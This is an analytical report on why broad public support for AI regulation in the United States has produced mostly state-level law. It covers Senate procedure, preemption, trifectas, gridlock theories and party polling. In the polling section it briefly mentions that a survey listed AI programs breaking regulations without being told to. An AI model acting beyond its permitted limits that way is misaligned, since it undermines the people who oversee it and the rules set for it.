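# The Party Politics of AI Regulation in the United States: Why Public Support Has Produced Uneven Law

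## Who makes AI law in the United States, and by what rules

Most regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States comes from the states. Congress has passed a few narrow laws, such as a 2025 act against publishing intimate images of people without their consent, but no general statute on how companies may build, test or sell AI systems. State legislatures have passed many AI laws, under both Republican and Democratic majorities. Public opinion does not explain the difference, because the same voters elect Congress and the legislatures, and large majorities of them in both parties tell pollsters that they want government to regulate AI.

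Part of the explanation is that more people can usually block a federal bill than a state bill. A federal law can also displace state laws on the same matter, which lawyers call preemption, so a member of Congress who likes a proposed national rule may still vote against it to protect a stricter rule in their own state. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, a commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation, argued that Congress is the right place to settle the question, but conceded that it was gridlocked and that a patchwork of state rules looked inevitable.

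### How a bill gets through Congress

The House of Representatives has 435 voting members and the Senate has 100. A bill becomes law when both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it. Each bill first goes to a committee, whose chair comes from the majority party and decides whether the bill gets a hearing or a vote. Most bills get neither and advance no further.

AI fits this system badly because no single committee has jurisdiction over it. One committee handles liability, another handles export controls on chips, and a third handles electricity for data centers (the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models). Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, complained in a November 19 letter that the Senate was acting too slowly on AI. He suggested a select committee with its own staff and powers (Hickenlooper, 2026). Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland responded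 by proposing a joint committee because, he argued, AI affects the work of every standing committee in the Senate (Giella, 2026).

In the House, the majority party's leaders control which bills reach the floor, and bills pass by a simple majority. A majority party that votes together therefore has nearly complete control, though parties with thin majorities seldom do. PolitiFact calculated that expected resignations would leave Republicans with 217 seats to the Democrats' 215 in early 2025, so a single Republican defector could defeat any bill that all Democrats opposed.

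Passing a bill is harder in the Senate, where debate on most bills can continue until 60 senators vote to end it. This lets 41 senators block a bill that the other 59 support, a tactic called the filibuster. Senators no longer have to speak for hours to filibuster a bill; the minority can simply withhold its votes. The filibuster is based on the Senate's own rules, not the Constitution, and a majority of senators could abolish it.

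Budget bills can avoid the filibuster through reconciliation. Congress first adopts a budget resolution instructing its committees to change spending, revenue or the debt limit by set amounts. The law caps Senate debate on the resulting bill, so a simple majority can pass it. Under the Byrd rule, however, any senator may object to a provision that leaves spending and revenue unchanged, or that changes them only as a side effect of some other purpose. If the chair upholds the objection, the provision is removed unless 60 senators vote to keep it. A tax on data centers would probably survive an objection, but a duty to test AI models before release almost certainly would not, because it is meant to change what companies do and would barely affect the federal budget.

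Drafters try to get around the Byrd rule by attaching money to the policy they want, for instance by making a federal grant depend on what a state does. In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tried to pass a moratorium on state AI laws through a reconciliation bill. The Senate rejected the moratorium 99 to 1.

The other route is to attach an AI provision to a must-pass bill, especially the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. Members add unrelated measures to it because few colleagues will vote against the military's budget plans over one provision they oppose. The whole bill still needs 60 votes to get past a filibuster, but the AI provision doesn't need 60 votes of its own. Committee and party leaders settle much of the final text in private, so a provision can become law or be dropped with very little debate.

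After both chambers pass a bill, the president may veto it, even if it is a reconciliation bill. Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member votes.

### What states, cities and counties can do on their own

States do not need permission from Congress to regulate AI. The Constitution gives Congress specific powers, of which the power over interstate commerce matters most here, and leaves states general authority over health, safety and welfare. A state can require companies to disclose how they test their models, restrict how landlords or insurers use algorithms, or let injured people sue. Opponents of state AI laws invoke two limits on this authority. States cannot violate constitutional rights such as free speech, and courts will strike down state laws that discriminate against interstate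 commerce or burden it too heavily.

In most states, a simple majority in each chamber and the governor's signature are enough to make law. A party that holds the governorship and both chambers has a "trifecta". The other party then cannot block a bill, though disagreements within the majority party still can. The president cannot veto a state bill. Rotimi Adeoye emphasized this in *The New York Times* after the November 2026 elections, and Mathis (2026) quoted the passage with approval in *Forget DC. Democrats will dominate state capitals in 2027*.

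State attorneys general, the states' chief lawyers, cannot write statutes, but they can sue AI companies under consumer-protection laws that are decades old and don't mention computers. A settlement can change a company's conduct nationwide. They also decide how vigorously to enforce and defend their own state's laws. Colorado's attorney general agreed in April 2026 to pause enforcement of the state's AI act on the same day the federal Justice Department joined a lawsuit against the act, as Jung recounts. In 43 states voters elect the attorney general directly, so the attorney general and the governor may come from different parties. Which party holds the office therefore matters, and in November Democrats took it from Republicans in Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa and Kansas, according to Ascher (2026) in *S026*, a newsletter on state legislatures. The Texas office had led conservative lawsuits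 against Democratic presidents for years.

Cities and counties have only the authority their state grants them, and the state can take it back. They usually control land use through zoning and building permits, and sometimes they also control water connections and local tax breaks. A county board can often refuse a site for a data center that would run an AI model, but it has no practical way to regulate the model's design.

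### Preemption: floors and ceilings

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", so it overrides conflicting state law. *Federal Preemption* (Sykes and Vanatko, 2019), a Congressional Research Service primer, explains how courts apply the clause. Preemption is express when a federal statute or regulation explicitly displaces state law. It is implied when courts infer from the structure and purpose of a federal law that Congress meant to displace state law.

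The Congressional Research Service primer divides implied preemption into field and conflict preemption. Field preemption occurs when federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that states have no room to regulate. Conflict preemption occurs when a company cannot obey both federal and state law, or when the state law obstructs what Congress set out to achieve. For example, if federal law required a company to keep a security report secret and a state required it to publish the same report, federal law would override the state's rule even without a preemption clause.

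Express preemption comes in two main forms, and most of the argument over AI in Congress is about which one a bill contains. Floor preemption sets a federal minimum. Duke University (2022) describes it as an express preemption clause with an exception that saves stricter state laws. A ChangeLab Solutions memo gives the example of the Clean Water Act, which bars states from having weaker water standards than the federal ones but allows tougher ones, which many states have. Ceiling preemption bars states from requiring more than federal law does.

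Suppose a state requires AI developers to report any serious safety incident to the government within 3 days, and Congress then passes a law with a 15-day deadline. If the federal law is a floor, developers covered by the state rule must still report within 3 days. If the federal law is a ceiling, it overrides the state rule, and those developers have 15 days, as they would in any other state. In both cases, a developer in a state with a 30-day limit must still meet the 15-day federal deadline.

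This is why supporters of strict rules may oppose a federal AI bill that contains real obligations. A 15-day federal rule is a gain for a state with no law under either version, but as a ceiling it weakens the law in the state with the 3-day rule. If Congress puts no federal duty in place of the state ones, a moratorium on enforcing state AI laws is the extreme case, a ceiling set at zero for a fixed number of years.

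Real bills mix these forms and limit their scope. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would block state rules aimed at developing AI models. The block would last only three years and would not affect state laws on how people use the finished product.

Even a carefully drafted express preemption clause leaves some uncertainty, because a court can still find implied preemption. The Supreme Court did so in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). The federal car-safety statute had a clause preserving ordinary lawsuits, yet the Court threw out a claim that Honda should have installed an airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately given carmakers a choice of safety devices. Jung argues that a Senate bill on voluntary AI standards would similarly let federal agencies occupy the whole field. That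 argument seems weak, because voluntary standards do little to show that federal regulation is pervasive.

A president uses an executive order to direct federal officials, but it cannot do what these statutes do, because it has legal force only so far as the Constitution or an act of Congress already gives the president that power. The Supremacy Clause covers the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties. Federal agencies can sometimes preempt state law by regulation, but only with authority from Congress. President Trump's order of December 2025 against state AI laws therefore told agencies to look for grounds to sue, withhold grants or issue rules of their own, but did not repeal any state laws. Lawsuits can challenge only one law at a time, as Jung points out, and the plaintiff has to prove each case.

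### Who holds power

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, but Republicans keep control until the new members take their seats in January. The table counts independent senators with the party they caucus with. Its House figures for the first two periods come from the U.S. House of Representatives' *Party Divisions of the House of Representatives, 1789 to Present*, and show election results, not later vacancies. For the Senate, the 51–49 division before the 2024 election comes from Ballotpedia's *U.S. Senate*, and the 53–47 division after it comes from PolitiFact. The 2027 figures come from ABC News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026).

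| Period | President | House majority | Senate majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | Joe Biden, Democrat | Republican, 222 of 435 | Democratic, 51 of 100 |
| 2025–26 | Donald Trump, Republican | Republican, 220 of 435 | Republican, 53 of 100 |
| From January 2027 | Donald Trump, Republican | Democratic, at least 259 of 435 | Democratic, 56 of 100 |

Republicans have at least 173 House seats in the new Congress, and three seats remain undecided. Skinner (2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*) reported that Minnesota would certify a recount in one district on December 8 and that Louisiana would hold two runoffs on December 12.

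Neither party has had 60 senators at any point in the table, so every AI bill since 2023 that went through the Senate's ordinary procedure has needed votes from both parties. Even in 2025 and 2026, when Republicans held the presidency and both chambers, the filibuster gave Democrats a say over any AI bill outside reconciliation. Such bills will still need votes from both parties in January, when Democrats will be four votes short of ending a filibuster. Even if they get those four votes, they face Trump's veto. To override it, they would need votes from 11 senators and, depending on the undecided seats, 28 to 31 representatives outside their own ranks.

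Power changes hands more completely in the states. Brookings (2026) counted the trifectas before the election. The figures for 2027 come from Pantazi's *75% of Americans could have a Democratic governor* (2026) and are based on vote leads the day after the election.

| State governments | Republican trifectas | Democratic trifectas | Divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until the new terms begin | 23 | 16 | 11 |
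| In 2027 | 18 | 22 | 10 |

Mathis still counted 22 Democratic trifectas on December 2. Ascher named five states where Republicans lost theirs (Georgia, Texas, New Hampshire, Ohio and Iowa), which reduces the Republican total from 23 to 18. Democrats gained full control in Arizona, Michigan, Minnesota, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Pantazi estimates that 53% of Americans will live under a Democratic trifecta and 24% under a Republican one, down from 42%.

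These numbers measure how easily a party can pass what it wants, but not how much it wants an AI law. Mathis reports that the priorities of the newly empowered Democrats in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Minnesota are affordability, voting rights and health insurance.

### The camps inside the parties

Party labels are a poor guide to positions on AI because both parties have a populist wing. Populists frame politics as a conflict between ordinary people and a powerful elite, which in arguments over AI is mostly technology companies and their owners. People can also want strict AI rules for non-populist reasons, such as fear of a catastrophic accident.

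Republicans who favor light rules, most prominently Trump and Cruz, want a single national standard that imposes few duties. Trump's order called for one that is "minimally burdensome". Republican populists, such as Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, see that as a favor to companies they already blame for harming children and threatening workers' jobs. Among Democrats, Trahan and Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington have sought a national standard they can negotiate with Republicans, and Trahan's draft accepts some limits on state law to get one. Democratic populists want tougher rules and see little reason to bargain with the industry. The most prominent is Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats. Many politicians don't fit neatly into any of these groups. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, led the effort to remove Cruz's moratorium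 in 2025, but in March 2026 she released a draft bill that would itself preempt conflicting state laws.

The Senate Democrats' vote for majority leader on December 1 was a rough test of strength between Chuck Schumer of New York, who has led them since 2017, and Van Hollen, who had campaigned on stricter AI regulation. Schumer kept the job, but Lee (2026), in *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer*, counted 12 votes for Van Hollen. Van Hollen's letter to Hickenlooper made the populist argument that the public, not a handful of technology leaders, should decide how AI develops, but its remedies were conventional for a legislator: independent evaluations of AI companies, legal liability for developers, and a revived congressional office to assess new technology.

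Twelve votes out of 56 is a rough gauge at best. Van Hollen also ran against the party's style of leadership, and Schumer's office had promised its own comprehensive AI legislation, Giella reported. Van Hollen's declared supporters before the vote included both Sanders and Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, a former CIA analyst from the party's center.

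## Theories of why widely supported policies do not become law

Popular proposals often fail in Congress, including on subjects unrelated to AI. Political scientists have argued for decades about why, and they mostly disagree about who blocks them: a minority of senators, the leaders of the majority party, business lobbies, or well-off Americans in general. They developed their theories using cases such as family leave, corporate takeovers and smoking bans, so the predictions about AI below are this report's inferences from those theories.

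### Pivotal politics: the 60th vote and the 67th

Krehbiel (1996), in *Institutional and Partisan Sources of Gridlock*, argued that a bill's passage usually depends on a senator further from the center than the middle senator, whose vote makes a majority. A bill needs 60 votes to get past a filibuster and 67 to override a veto, so the senators who would cast the 60th and 67th votes, called pivots, can block bills that the middle senator wants.

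Political scientists use the term "gridlock interval" for the range of policies that stay in place because a veto or filibuster would block any change. The range can be found by ranking the 100 senators from those who want the strictest federal AI rules to those who want the loosest. If the president dislikes strict rules, as Trump does, a bill to tighten them needs 67 votes to override a veto, so it must win over the 67th senator. The president would sign a bill to loosen them, but it needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so it must win over the 41st senator. If current policy lies between what these two senators want, it will not change, because 34 senators will uphold the veto of a stricter bill and 41 will filibuster a looser one.

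Magazinnik uses family leave as an example in the MIT lecture slides *Introduction to the American Political Process*. The middle legislator wanted a law, but the president would veto it, and the legislator whose vote was needed to override the veto preferred no change. George H. W. Bush vetoed family leave bills twice, and Bill Clinton signed one within weeks of taking office in 1993.

The next table shows how many votes a bill needs from one party if every senator in the other party backs it.

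| Senate | Party backing the bill | To end a filibuster | To override a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–26 | Republicans (53) | 7 Democrats | 14 Democrats |
| 2025–26 | Democrats (47) | 13 Republicans | 20 Republicans |
| From January 2027 | Democrats (56) | 4 Republicans | 11 Republicans |
| From January 2027 | Republicans (44) | 16 Democrats | 23 Democrats |

Each defector raises the number by one. Ending a filibuster takes three-fifths of all sitting senators, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate*, so an absent senator in effect votes no. An absence can make a veto override easier, however, because an override counts only those who vote. The chamber where the bill started votes first, and if it fails to override, the other chamber never votes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Veto Override Procedure in the House and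 Senate* (2015).

An override also needs 290 votes in the House. In 2025 that meant all 215 elected Democrats plus 75 Republicans. Democrats won a Minnesota recount on December 3 and now have 260 seats, with two races uncalled (Lee, 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*). From January, an override will therefore need every Democrat plus 28 to 30 Republicans.

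*Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (Greene, 2026) reports that Democrats are split on abolishing the filibuster. *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (Independent Voter News, 2026) cites a calculation by the group Expand Democracy that the party can lose at most five of its 56 votes, because Vice President Vance would break a tie against abolition. Four members of the caucus have already come out against it. Abolition would also leave the president's veto in place, so it would not help a bill that Trump opposes. It might help a bill he likes, because 44 Republicans, six Democrats and Vance could then pass it if Democratic leaders let it reach the floor.

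The Republican majority could also have ended the filibuster. Trump wanted Senate Republicans to do so for a voter ID bill, according to Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026), but the 60-vote threshold was still in place in December. The filibuster survives partly because some senators in each majority prefer to keep it.

The theory leaves more room for change than it first appears to. Suppose strictness runs from 0, meaning no federal AI rules, to 100. Current policy is 0, the middle senator wants 50, and the 67th senator, whose vote is needed to override a veto, wants 15. The 67th senator will accept any law that is closer to 15 than 0 is, which means anything under 30. The middle senator can't get 50 but can get almost 30. More generally, if current policy is *q* and the pivotal senator, here the 67th, wants *p*, that senator will accept anything up to 2*p* − *q*. *Revolving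 Gridlock*, a book by David Brady and Craig Volden, describes this kind of bargaining under the first President Bush, when Democrats could weaken a bill until they had the votes to override him.

The pivotal politics model does not easily explain the lack of a general federal AI law. Federal policy starts near the no-regulation end of the scale, and in this model extreme starting points are the easiest to move. Complete gridlock would require at least 34 senators who want almost no regulation. Alternatively, a single scale may be wrong for AI. As Magazinnik points out, the model assumes one dimension, no parties and no interest groups. An AI bill with ceiling preemption would strengthen the federal rule but weaken stricter state rules, so senators who want strict rules may vote with those who want none.

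The evidence for the theory is decent but not overwhelming. Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) argued that it explains two familiar facts, that gridlock happens even when one party controls everything and that the bills that do pass usually have large majorities from both parties. Early tests gave little support to its central prediction, that a wider gridlock interval means fewer laws. Gray and Jenkins (2017), in *Pivotal Politics and the ideological content of Landmark Laws*, thought those tests had failed to distinguish two kinds of law. When they separated major laws that divide people by ideology from those that don't, a wider interval was associated with fewer ideological laws and more non-ideological ones.

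The main objection to Krehbiel's theory is that parties matter more than it allows. Howell, Adler and colleagues found in *Divided Government and the Legislative Productivity of Congress, 1945-94* that divided government cuts the number of landmark laws by about 30%, an effect Krehbiel plays down. To deny the other party a win, senators may also block a bill they would otherwise accept.

For AI, the theory implies that Congress will pass weak or narrow bills with many votes from both parties. Any bill that Trump opposes should fail until 2029 unless it attracts those 11 Republican senators, so the 2026 election should change less than the seat counts suggest. The Gray and Jenkins result implies that this forecast also depends on whether members see a given AI question as ideological. They may not see a ban on fake intimate images that way, but they almost certainly would see a broad licensing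 scheme for AI developers as ideological.

### Agenda control: the votes that never happen

In *Setting the Agenda* (2005), Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins described the majority party in the House as a cartel. Its members give their leaders control of the schedule, and in return the leaders keep off the floor any bill that most of the party opposes, even if it would pass. This protects members because a public fight within the party damages its reputation, and they all run under the same label.

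Their main evidence was a count of "rolls", votes in which a bill passes although most members of a party vote against it. In more than a century of House votes, this almost never happened to the majority party but happened many times to the minority party. Skeptics reply that this pattern could arise without help from leaders. The member in the middle of the House normally belongs to the majority party and agrees with most of it, so few bills would pass over that party's objections anyway. Gray and Jenkins also found that pivots explained the output of ideological laws better than agenda control did.

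Still, leaders sometimes refuse to hold votes on bills that nearly every member would support. In November 2025, 218 House members signed a petition to force a vote on releasing the government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which Republican leaders had resisted for months. The bill passed 427 to 1. Such petitions rarely succeed, because members of the majority party must publicly defy their leaders to sign one.

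When a bill dies in the Senate without a vote, it is hard to tell which theory explains the failure. A majority leader may leave a bill alone because it splits the party, or because a threatened filibuster would waste floor time. The House has no filibuster, so the two explanations are easier to tell apart there. A House bill that has 218 supporters but never gets a vote is evidence for agenda control.

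For 2025 and 2026, the theory implies that Republican leaders would avoid open votes on AI bills that set Hawley's wing against Cruz's. It also implies that from January Democratic leaders will avoid bills with ceiling preemption, because those divide the members who want a deal from the populists. The size of the majority also matters. Lee quotes Michele Swers, a Georgetown political scientist, on how small groups gain influence when a majority is narrow. With 220 seats and everyone voting, a party can lose two members and still pass a bill. With 260 it can lose 42, so a dozen Democratic rebels won't be able to stop an AI bill by themselves.

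### Quiet politics: what happens when few people are watching

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper argued that business usually gets its way when an issue has low salience, meaning that voters give it little weight, whatever their position on it. Politicians gain nothing from mastering a technical subject that no voter asks about, so they rely on the companies' own experts and often let them draft the rules in informal working groups. Once the subject becomes a big public issue, politicians have a reason to defy the companies, and expertise and access matter less.

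Culpepper's main cases were rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Few voters followed the subject, and the rules largely suited corporate managers whether the left or the right was in power. Managers had a much harder time getting the rules they wanted on executive pay, because newspapers covered it heavily.

American evidence supports the same argument, though it doesn't test the part about business. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips 2012) found that state policy is more likely to match majority opinion on salient issues. But *Democratic deficit on salient issues*, a later article on immigration and health care in the states, confirmed with newer data that policy and opinion often differ even on such issues.

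Gun control is a counterexample to the idea that salience leads to regulation, since it has been highly salient for decades without producing much federal law. Attention to an issue can prompt party leaders to take opposing positions, which voters then adopt from their own party. If that happens with AI, rising salience could both weaken the companies' influence and widen the gap between the parties. Under the theory of quiet politics, the first effect should lead to more regulation, while under pivotal politics the second should lead to more gridlock.

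The theory predicts that the same industry-friendly provision will do better in closed negotiations over a must-pass bill than in a recorded vote that the press is covering. Companies should also do better on testing standards and definitions than on issues more visible to the public, such as children's safety or a data center at the edge of town.

### Unequal influence: whose opinions count

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page made a stronger claim in 2014, that most people's opinions have little effect on policy whether or not the public is paying attention. According to The Journalist's Resource, they used survey questions about 1,779 policies proposed between 1981 and 2002. For each policy, they estimated support among people at the middle and the 90th percentile of income, added the positions of major interest groups, and checked whether the government adopted the policy within four years.

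Taken separately, the preferences of average citizens, affluent people and interest groups all seemed to matter. When Gilens and Page put them into one statistical model, affluent people and interest groups still had influence, but average citizens had "little or no independent influence". The government adopted about 18% of the changes that one in five affluent people supported, and about 45% of those that four in five supported. Even the affluent failed to get most of the changes they wanted, which suggests that a good part of what looks like unequal influence is the difficulty of passing anything.

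The replies concentrated on how rarely middle-income and affluent people disagree. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalyzed the same data and found that majorities of the two groups took the same side on 1,594 of the 1,779 questions. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. Peter Enns argued that policy would look much the same if politicians listened only to the middle. Bashir (2015) argued that the original model tends to underestimate the influence of middle-income people.

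These are serious objections to the popular reading that the United States is an oligarchy, but they weaken the finding on interest groups less, and that finding matters most for AI. Someone at the 90th income percentile is a comfortable professional, not the owner of an AI company, and may well want the same AI rules as everyone else. If so, affluent opinion can't explain why Congress has passed so little, and organized business becomes the main explanation.

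This theory predicts that federal AI law will go roughly as far as the industry will tolerate, no matter how large the majorities that want it to go further. It predicts much less when AI developers disagree with one another or with publishers, insurers and other businesses that AI affects. Super PAC spending, discussed later in this report, is one indication of what the companies want, but it does not show whether they got the laws they wanted.

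### Why states fall short of opinion too, and why they differ

Lax and Phillips used national surveys to estimate opinion in each state on 39 policies, including abortion, health care and education. They found that state policy matched the majority only about half the time. If the filibuster were the main obstacle to popular policies, the match should be much closer, since state governments have no 60-vote Senate.

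They also found that policy was highly responsive to opinion, meaning that states with more support for a policy were more likely to adopt it. Policy can be responsive in this sense even when majorities don't get what they want. If 55% of voters in one state and 75% in another want a law, and only the second state passes it, policy has followed opinion, but the first state's majority still doesn't have the law it wanted. A proposal often needs much more than 50% support before a legislature will act on it.

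Other measures show slightly more agreement between policy and public opinion. Matsusaka's *Institutions and Popular Control of Public Policy* examined 10 issues in all 50 states and found that policy matched majority opinion 59% of the time, only 9 points better than chance. Matches were 17 to 19 points more common in states where citizens can put laws on the ballot. Matsusaka (2025) found that individual state legislators voted with majority opinion 66% of the time. The studies cover different issues, so the gap between that 66% and the roughly half of policies that match opinion may mean little, but it is consistent with the idea that some popular bills fail in committee or pass only one chamber.

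All of these figures depend on the survey questions. People may support a policy described in one line and change their minds when they hear its cost. Researchers also tend to choose contested issues, which makes a mismatch between public opinion and law more likely. With those caveats, the studies imply that states will pass more AI law than Congress but less than their voters say they want. State law should come closest to what voters want where support is overwhelming, the issue is salient, or voters can bypass the legislature.

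Research on how policies spread offers one explanation of which states act. Charles Shipan and Craig Volden studied smoking restrictions in 675 American cities between 1975 and 2000 and distinguished four reasons why one government copies another: officials may learn that a policy works, worry about losing business to neighbors, imitate a bigger place, or respond to pressure from a higher level of government. None of these requires the same party to control both governments. If AI laws spread this way, bills with similar wording should appear in both Republican and Democratic states, and fear of losing AI companies should hold back states that have many of them.

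Jacob Grumbach thinks party has become much more important to state policy. *From Backwaters to Major Policymakers* (2018) tracked 16 policy areas from 1970 to 2014 and found that Republican and Democratic states had moved apart in most of them, with education and criminal justice as exceptions. National donors and activists who can't get a bill through Congress take it to friendly states instead. Gridlock in Washington therefore produces more state law and makes that law more partisan.

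Devin Caughey, Christopher Warshaw and Yiqing Xu found a similar trend in 2017 but a smaller effect. Party control hardly affected how liberal state policy was before the 1980s. It has mattered more since, but long-standing differences between states are still far larger than the change that follows when a state switches party. If Grumbach is right, the six states where Democrats have just won trifectas should soon pass noticeably stricter AI laws. Caughey, Warshaw and Xu's findings suggest that the change will be modest and that Pennsylvania's policies, for example, will stay mostly as they are.

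AI is also a new issue, and both parties have a populist wing that distrusts technology companies. Laws may spread across party lines at first and diverge later, once national leaders tell their supporters which side to take.

| Theory | What it predicts for AI | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Pivotal politics | Congress passes narrow or weak bills with support from both parties; little changes in 2027 if Trump objects | A bill with 60 sure votes in the Senate, a House majority and no veto threat still fails |
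| Agenda control | Leaders avoid votes on AI bills that split their own party | House leaders regularly bring such bills to the floor |
| Quiet politics | Companies win on obscure provisions and lose on visible ones | Companies do as well in publicized votes as in private talks |
| Unequal influence | Federal law goes no further than organized business will accept | Strict federal rules pass over united business opposition |
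| Democratic deficit in the states | States act more than Congress but less than their voters want | State AI laws match majority opinion nearly everywhere |
| Policy diffusion | Similar laws appear in Republican and Democratic states | Laws spread only among states run by the same party |
| Partisan divergence | Democratic and Republican trifectas pass increasingly different laws | Party control makes little difference to what states pass |

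## Opinion polls: what voters of each party want

The size of the majority for AI regulation in each party, and the gap between the parties, depend a great deal on the question asked. Few of the polls measure salience, the most important factor in the theory of quiet politics.

### Regulation in general

In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Among all 1,320 adults polled between June 16 and July 19, 2026, 68% said too little, 22% about the right amount and 8% too much. The most reliable polls, including this one, recruit people at random, usually from lists of home addresses, instead of relying on volunteers who sign up to take surveys.

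The sample included 643 Democrats and 515 Republicans, so either party's figure could be off by 5 or 6 points. The gap between the parties is real, but its exact size is uncertain. When the center asked mostly the same people the same question in February and March, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said "too little." The change since then is small enough to be due to chance.

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 randomly recruited adults on September 24–28. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% held this view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government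 to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. The parties agreed on both goals. Republicans cared more than Democrats about economic growth and competition with China, while Democrats cared more about environmental harm.

Republicans sometimes support AI regulation more than Democrats do. A Vanderbilt University poll in March 2026 found that 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats favored regulating AI, according to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026).

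Americans are also more likely to want tighter regulation of AI than of other industries. In March 2026 the polling company YouGov asked 1,116 adult citizens whether industries should face more or less regulation, showing each person a random 25 from a list of 45. AI ranked first in YouGov's *Industry Regulation* (2026), with 59% wanting much more regulation and another 20% somewhat more. Cryptocurrency came second, with 44% wanting much more, ahead of health insurance, firearms and tobacco. This suggests that support for regulating AI reflects more than a general preference for regulation, though AI was the least regulated of these industries to begin with.

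Most people also say they would accept slower AI development to keep safety rules. In a 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that studies technological rivalry with China, 80% of adults wanted to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted the fastest possible development even with fewer rules. Support for maintaining the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among Republicans. The question combined AI safety with data security, so the poll doesn't show how many people would slow AI down for safety alone.

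### Testing, disclosure, children and liability

Support tends to be even higher when the pollster names a particular duty. In July 2026 the polling company Verasight asked 1,690 adults about the most powerful AI systems (*Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026). 89% wanted companies to publish their safety-test results, and the same share supported independent review before release. Fewer, 80%, supported letting the federal government block a risky system.

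Polls that find very high support for a proposal usually haven't mentioned its drawbacks. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland tries to correct for this by having people read arguments for and against a proposal before they answer. In its August 2025 survey, 74% supported requiring companies to tell the government, on request, how they trained AI systems that make decisions about people. Support was nearly the same among Republicans (77%) and Democrats (76%). Most people supported the rule even though a majority found the argument that it was government overreach and violated companies' privacy convincing.

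The survey is better evidence of firm support than a one-line question. It may still have influenced answers a little, because its questionnaire (Program for Public Consultation, 2025) lists things AI programs have done wrong, such as breaking regulations without being told to, before presenting the proposals.

Groups that campaign for AI safeguards have concentrated on Republicans, whose party controlled Washington. In a May 2026 poll of Republican voters by Americans for Responsible Innovation, 71% chose mandatory testing, 17% chose voluntary testing by the companies, and 12% chose release without any testing, according to The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026). The AI Policy Institute, another such group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10–11 and found that 64% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats supported a formal government review of advanced models,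 according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram.

Democrats and Republicans both worry about children's safety online. In the summer Annenberg survey, 61% of respondents expected AI to make children less safe online over the next ten years, including 66% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans.

The best-known polls on liability are older and cover only California. In July 2024 the AI Policy Institute asked Californians about SB 1047, a state bill that would have required safety tests and made developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken precautions. Fifty-nine percent supported the bill and 20% opposed it. The question described the tests and liability together, so the result doesn't show what people thought of liability alone.

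### Who should make the rules

In an Annenberg survey from February and March 2026, 52% of Americans said the federal government should take the lead on regulating AI, 15% said state governments should, and 33% weren't sure. Democrats preferred federal leadership by 57% to 15% and Republicans by 47% to 15%. Balara (2025) reported that voters in a December 2025 Fox News poll also disagreed about who should regulate AI, although 8 in 10 wanted careful development.

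An industry lobbyist could cite the Annenberg result in favor of a single national standard, but voters are much less supportive when asked about stopping states from acting. In November 2025, House Republican leaders were considering a preemption clause for the annual defense bill. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that opposes preemption, had YouGov ask voters about adding one to "a military spending bill". In a summary of the results, the institute reported 57% against and 19% in favor.

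On November 26, YouGov asked 14,928 adults a plainer question, about "the federal government blocking states from passing their own laws regulating AI", with no mention of the military. Their answers were far more scattered. None of the five options drew more than 30%, and the split between the two sides was nowhere near 3 to 1 (YouGov, 2025). Some of the opposition in the institute's poll was probably to the tactic, since people who have no opinion on preemption may still dislike attaching it to a military bill.

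A third poll, by the progressive group Demand Progress (2025), described a bill in Congress that would prevent states from passing AI laws. It appears to have found 52% against the bill and 35% for it. Democrats opposed it 57% to 30% and Republicans 47% to 41%, which suggests that Republican voters are closely divided when asked about a specific bill rather than regulation in general.

These results are consistent with the preference for federal leadership. A voter may want Congress to write the main rules and still object to a law that blocks state laws before Congress has written its own. All three questions describe ceiling preemption or a moratorium on state laws, so they don't measure opinion about floor preemption.

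### Trust in government and companies

The public wants the government to regulate AI but doubts that it can do so effectively. In a Pew survey of 5,119 adults on February 17–23, 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026), 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly (The Next Web, 2026).

People seem equally wary of rules that companies write for themselves. In the Verasight poll, 43% thought industry-drafted regulations existed mainly to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they existed mainly to protect the public.

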